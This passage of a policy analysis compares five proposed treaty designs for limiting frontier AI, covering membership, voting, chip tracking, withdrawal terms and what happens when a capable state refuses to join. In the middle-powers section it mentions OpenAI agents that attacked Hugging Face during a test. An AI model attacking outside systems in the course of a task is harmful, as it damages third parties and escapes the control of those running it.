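| Standards and tests | Skilled experts | Observed participation, uncertain influence | Yes |

States outside the agreement mostly need great capability or a very large market to use the channels with the largest effects. Standards and testing are the most accessible channels, but experts from these states can't make anyone use the tests they improve.

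Sceptics think middle powers are too dependent to use the channels they have. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Business Standard that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Chatham House says middle powers are not forming alliances to pool resources and gain leverage.

The spending figures support the sceptics. Brookings reports that the European Union has invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories and hopes for €30 billion of public and private money. That sum is about 5 per cent of the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026. Even Japan's most promising national project, Noetra, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so its future could depend on an American licence.

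The United States, in turn, needs Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Japanese materials. But Brookings, which favours a middle-power coalition, advises against using these supplies as leverage. It expects the United States to react even to a careful coalition, perhaps by placing licence conditions on chips or using its security relationships to discourage members. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the Netherlands doesn't fully control exports of its lithography machines. A government that cut off chip supplies would also hurt its own leading companies first.

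Middle powers probably can't force the United States or China to accept a limit on frontier AI, as sceptics argue, but the sceptics' case is weaker for smaller aims. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that China has to court other countries to build a coalition, which gives power to uncommitted "swing countries". Kazakhstan, which can offer cheap electricity and minerals, has won a large American-backed data centre and Chinese investment at the same time. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers gain influence by combining complementary strengths in small groups of trusted partners, without trying to be independent in AI.

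Kazakhstan has used its position to get chips and investment, though, not to get anyone to accept safety rules. A swing state that also asked for inspections might find both sides less interested in courting it. It would have a better chance if several states that the leaders wanted as partners made the request together. They could, for instance, admit new data centres only if the owners let independent evaluators in. Nobody has tried this yet with a frontier developer.

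## Proposed treaties and their rules on membership

A treaty's drafters can largely decide in advance how much influence outside states will have, because they choose who has to join first, who votes and what a state loses by staying out. Five proposals for frontier AI differ widely in these choices and in how developed they are. One is a full draft with fifteen articles, two are plans in research papers, one is a newspaper commentary, and one is little more than a suggestion in a speech.

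| Design | Who must join first | How others get in | Who decides | What non-members lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two leading powers first | United States and China | By accepting the limits and inspections | The two founders, by consensus | Chips and chipmaking equipment, with sanctions, sabotage or force in reserve |
| Allied chip suppliers first | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | By regulating frontier AI to an agreed standard | The participating states, with an agency to check compliance | Large orders of the most advanced chips |
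| Certification of states | Any group with a large enough market | By passing an assessment of their national rules | An international certifying body | Sales of AI products to certified states, and possibly chips |
| Middle powers first | A group such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU states | Not settled | Not settled | Nothing directly, but their companies must pass tests to sell there |
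| United Nations framework convention | Any agreed number of states | By ratifying | All parties, probably by consensus | Nothing at first |

### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge from the first day. The two form an Executive Council that sets policy, pays the regular budget and can veto any decision by its technical staff. In an emergency, the head of the staff can change a training limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. The Council may invite other parties to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote, and the Council can amend the treaty without their consent.

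The founders' powers extend into other members' territory. Suppose a French company wanted to train a model with 10^23 operations, which is below the level that is banned but above the level at which approval is required. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. France would have no such power over an American company.

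The main argument for this arrangement is that two governments can revise a limit faster than a hundred can, and no limit would work without these two. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join once both have done so.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives every party one vote in a yearly conference. It also sets up a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the conference fills by region. No member has a veto, and most decisions need only a majority. Eight council members could therefore order an inspection of an American data centre even if the United States, China and the other five voted against it.

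Under the two-power draft, by contrast, the Council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspicious site, and no clause makes a member under suspicion abstain. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each power gather its own intelligence on the other, and by placing inspectors permanently at declared data centres, though that may not help much with undeclared ones. The council of 15 solves the veto problem but gives both powers a strong reason not to join.

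Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, but China is very unlikely to accept it as a party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan take on a member's duties without formally joining, as it has done with nuclear weapons. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

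Scher and colleagues also describe one possible route to the treaty. The two powers would first make a joint declaration, then set up secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports and warn each other of large training runs. They would test inspections and negotiate limits only after these steps. The two powers have barely begun this process, since they still had no working channel in mid-November.

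### Few members and the single outsider

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a separate post, MIRI sets out how states outside the agreement could undo it. The most obvious way is to build the forbidden system themselves, but there are slower ones:

- A few leading researchers could move to a non-member and take their expertise with them.
- A member could hide a forbidden project in a non-member's territory.
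- Companies outside could undercut those inside, which would then lobby their governments to stay out or leave.
- Research outside could make chips and algorithms more efficient, so that a dangerous project needed less hardware.

Watching outsiders costs money, even when they are harmless. This burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to pay for it.

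MIRI's proposed treaty would use inducements and penalties to get countries to join. Members could use the coalition's data centres for approved work, poorer members would get technical help, and the founders would pay much of the early cost of monitoring. Non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services. A researcher who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest.

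If none of this stops a dangerous project, the draft by Scher and colleagues lets any party take "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should normally come first. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but the state under attack has made no such promise and might well hit back. The agreement's own Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, it could not condemn an American strike unless the United States agreed.

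Critics object that one reckless outsider is enough to make everyone else's restraint pointless. MIRI accepts that a pause without global coverage can't remove the danger entirely, but argues that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker" if the members control the chip supply. This is a fair reply for states with few chips, but MIRI calls joining "vital" for states that already have many, which concedes much of the objection.

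The draft's exit rules could also discourage states from joining. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. This stops a state from joining to acquire chips and then leaving with them. But a government with 500,000 H100s that is unsure about the treaty may prefer to wait. It would lose them all if it joined and later left, but would keep them if it stayed out, unless the members took action against it.

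### Allied chip suppliers first

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would start with the states that control the chip supply. These states would withhold advanced chips from states that don't regulate frontier AI properly. An international agency would set the standards and help check compliance. A state that lost access could regain it by improving its rules.

The suppliers would refuse chips to states outside the agreement only after three earlier stages. They would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record who owns it. Belfield thinks this could begin with reports from just six companies. Next they would make each holder responsible for passing chips on properly, and carry out random audits. They would then require security features on the chips. One feature checks a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, since a chip moved to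 another continent takes slightly longer to answer. Another makes the chip stop working unless it regularly receives a signed permission.

The plan's great advantage is that it needs only a handful of governments, the United States and some of its allies, and extends existing export controls. States can't avoid it for long by stockpiling chips, which soon fall behind newer ones. Belfield also thinks the suppliers would have their own reasons to take part, since a government that has imposed safety rules on its companies won't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" that attracts business by having none.

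However, excluding China may produce a rival bloc. It would give China another reason to make its own chips and to organise other states, as it has already done with the World AI Cooperation Organization. Belfield replies that American controls cut China off anyway, so his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access.

That reply is incomplete because Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, given fears of espionage, general hostility between the two powers and China's objection to the export controls. China would then have to open its data centres to an organisation it couldn't join, which few governments would do. The way back would be more credible if the agency let China help set the standards.

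Smuggling is another difficulty. Belfield describes it as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power. His tracking stages might reduce smuggling, but they don't address chips already in China.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme could also seem unfair to other countries. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy many chips and could resent suppliers who tell them how to regulate AI. But they have a fairly clear way to join. They could pass the required laws and admit inspectors without giving up an ambition to match the United States.

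### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies, by checking whether each state's rules met minimum standards. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting specialised chips to those states. The proposal borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering.

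Trager and co-authors suggest that states could be required to apply these trade limits in order to be certified. Each new member would then make it more expensive for other states to stay out. Suppose a state sells $10 billion of AI products a year to each of ten countries, and meeting the standards would cost it $35 billion a year. If three of the ten are certified, the state stays out because it loses only $30 billion a year in sales. If a fourth joins, the loss rises to $40 billion, and the state does better by applying for a certificate. No particular state has to be among the founders, so no single state can prevent the system from starting.

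It is hard to decide which goods involve AI. Engineers may have used an uncertified model to design a car, and a bank may use one to answer its customers. A broad ban would stop a large part of world trade, and customs officers would have no way to enforce it. Members could limit the ban to AI models and services, whose origin is easier to establish, but an outsider would then lose much less, and a developer that gives its model away would lose almost nothing.

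The certifying body would also have to be willing to fail a powerful state. Assessors might be as lenient with a country that supplies most members' chips as the Financial Action Task Force has been with the United States. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a certified state's armed forces could train systems that nobody had assessed. This limit probably makes it easier for the leading powers to join, but it leaves out some of what their rivals fear most.

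### Middle powers first

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose starting without the United States or China. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of their Project Syndicate commentary, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should use access to their combined markets as leverage. A company could sell its AI there only if it passed tests before release and accepted independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to bring a common safety agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

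The plan puts pressure on companies, so it doesn't need the United States or China to sign. This is also why middle powers should act together. Suppose the tests would cost a developer 25, including the cost of delay, and the developer earns 20 from Europe and 15 from the other members. It would leave Europe if Europe acted alone, but it would accept the tests if refusing meant losing all 35.

A condition on sales covers only the models a company wants to sell. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so a check before release would have come too late. Members could require audits of everything a developer trains, including models it never releases, though companies would resist this much more strongly than a condition on sales. The plan also puts little pressure on open-weight developers who don't seek foreign customers.

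A second worry is that the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by refusing licences for chips. LaForge and Orr's supporters could reply that the rules would treat American, Chinese and domestic companies alike, and that the EU already requires testing of the most advanced models and has not lost its chip supply. That reply is reasonable for rules as mild as the EU's, but it might not hold for rules that required access to unreleased models.

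The coalition also has not formed yet. PYMNTS reports that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the September call by the end of October, but India and Japan, two of the largest markets on LaForge and Orr's list, were not original signatories.

### A framework convention under the United Nations

Singapore's foreign minister has suggested a framework convention like the one on climate change. This proposal has the best claim to legitimacy. The climate convention needed 50 ratifications to take effect, and every UN member could join on the same terms. Each party has one vote, but in practice the parties decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule. Later protocols bind only the states that ratify them.

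A similar AI convention would give a say to countries that have no frontier developer but could suffer from an accident. It would also let states such as Kazakhstan join without choosing between the American and Chinese groups. A state that later faced penalties under a protocol would find it harder to dismiss the rules as the work of a hostile bloc.

The obvious weakness of adopting a general convention first and binding rules later is that it can be slow. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets did not take effect until 2005. Supporters can cite the ozone treaties as a better precedent, since governments adopted the Vienna Convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol only two years later. But the ozone negotiators could count on substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Even two years is probably more than enough for open-weight AI models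 to catch up with today's closed ones.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests saving time by limiting training in the first treaty and postponing only the question of when to relax the limit. The ozone negotiators followed the opposite order, starting with the Vienna Convention, which imposed no binding limits. Finke's approach would make the first treaty much harder to sign, and ease of signing is the main attraction of a framework convention.

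### Who can prolong an agreement, and who can end it

The conditions for ending an agreement can also give a state power. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the limits they propose. Finke warns that if such a condition requires a particular state to take part in the project, that state gains "considerable influence" over how long the agreement lasts.

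Suppose 30 states promise to limit training until a joint project exists that includes China. If China has signed, it can prolong the limit by declining to join the project. If it hasn't signed, the clause is far more harmful, because China could keep its 30 rivals under the limit while training whatever it liked. The members could amend the condition or withdraw, but they might take months to do either and disagree about which.

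Finke recommends a five-year term. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

If a treaty limits training for a fixed term and every party must consent to an extension, any party that wants to resume training can end the limit by refusing. Finke suggests that the consent of a designated group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase, and drafters could apply the same rule to extensions. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and either founder can keep the limits in force even if all the other parties want to end them. Those parties can leave only by giving up their chips.

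Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because developers have built a large data centre in about that time. A member that gave notice on the day an outsider began building would be free to respond by the time the outsider had finished. With 12 months' notice, the outsider could use its new data centre for eight months before the member was free to respond. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

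Leaving it out would not necessarily prevent members from withdrawing. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the members is a likely example. However, if the drafters write at length about the danger of outsiders catching up, members will find it harder to claim later that it was unforeseen.

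### A capable state refuses for three years

The differences between the five designs are easiest to see when one state refuses to join. Suppose a state other than the United States or China has 500,000 H100s and a developer about six months behind the leaders, but can't make advanced chips. It refuses to join for three years, and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year.

Under the two-power agreement, the state can't buy replacements, so it ends with about 365,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these could perform nearly 4 × 10^26 operations in a month, almost 400 times the members' limit. The members have also stopped advancing, so the state needs to make up only six months' progress to take the lead. Modest improvements in its algorithms would outweigh the lost chips. If it needed a third less computing power each year for the same result, it could do more than twice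 as much after three years as at the start, despite having fewer chips. The chip ban alone therefore doesn't stop this state, and the members would have to persuade it to stop or sabotage its data centres to keep it from overtaking them.

The same ban hurts the state much more under Belfield's agreement, because his members keep training under supervision and buying chips. The state begins with 2.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If world capacity keeps growing by a factor of 3.3 each year, the state's share falls to about 0.05 per cent. It might still copy some of the members' methods or rent their chips, but it would struggle to stay near the frontier. Even after falling behind, it could still do harm with older capabilities.

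Under certification, the result depends on who buys from the state's developer. If the developer earns most of its money in certified countries, three years without those sales could ruin it, and the government would probably apply for a certificate much sooner. If the developer mainly serves its own government, the import ban hardly matters, and only a ban on chip sales would put pressure on the state.

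The middle-power plan could secure the developer's compliance even if the developer's government never joined. The company might accept audits in the first year to win customers in India and Europe, while its government still refused to sign three years later. Models that the developer trained only for its own government would remain untested.

A framework convention would take effect without a state that refused to join, and would put it at no disadvantage. Even with the ozone treaties, nearly four years passed between the adoption of the convention and its protocol taking effect. On that timetable, a state could refuse for three years and still join before any limits applied.

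A refusal by one of the two leading powers changes most of these results.

| Design | China refuses | The United States refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The two leading powers first | It can't start | It can't start |
| Allied chip suppliers first | It starts as planned, with six of the eleven leading developers outside | It probably fails, because the other suppliers would have to cut off their largest customer |
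| Certification of states | It can start, but people in member states can still download Chinese models | It can start, but members would have to give up American AI services or make an exception |
| Middle powers first | It starts as planned, with little hold over developers that give models away | It starts as planned, and works through companies that want to sell abroad |
| United Nations framework convention | It can start, but without limits | It can start, but without limits |

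A state that joins late may also bring a model that members were forbidden to train. Suppose the state with 500,000 H100s spends its three years outside training a model far above the two-power agreement's limit, and then signs. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans such training runs and restricts further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect, but no clause clearly settles whether a new member may keep using a model it trained while outside. If it may, refusing for three years and then joining could be better for the state than joining at once. The drafters could remove that incentive by forbidding new members to use any model they trained above the limit after the treaty opened for signature.
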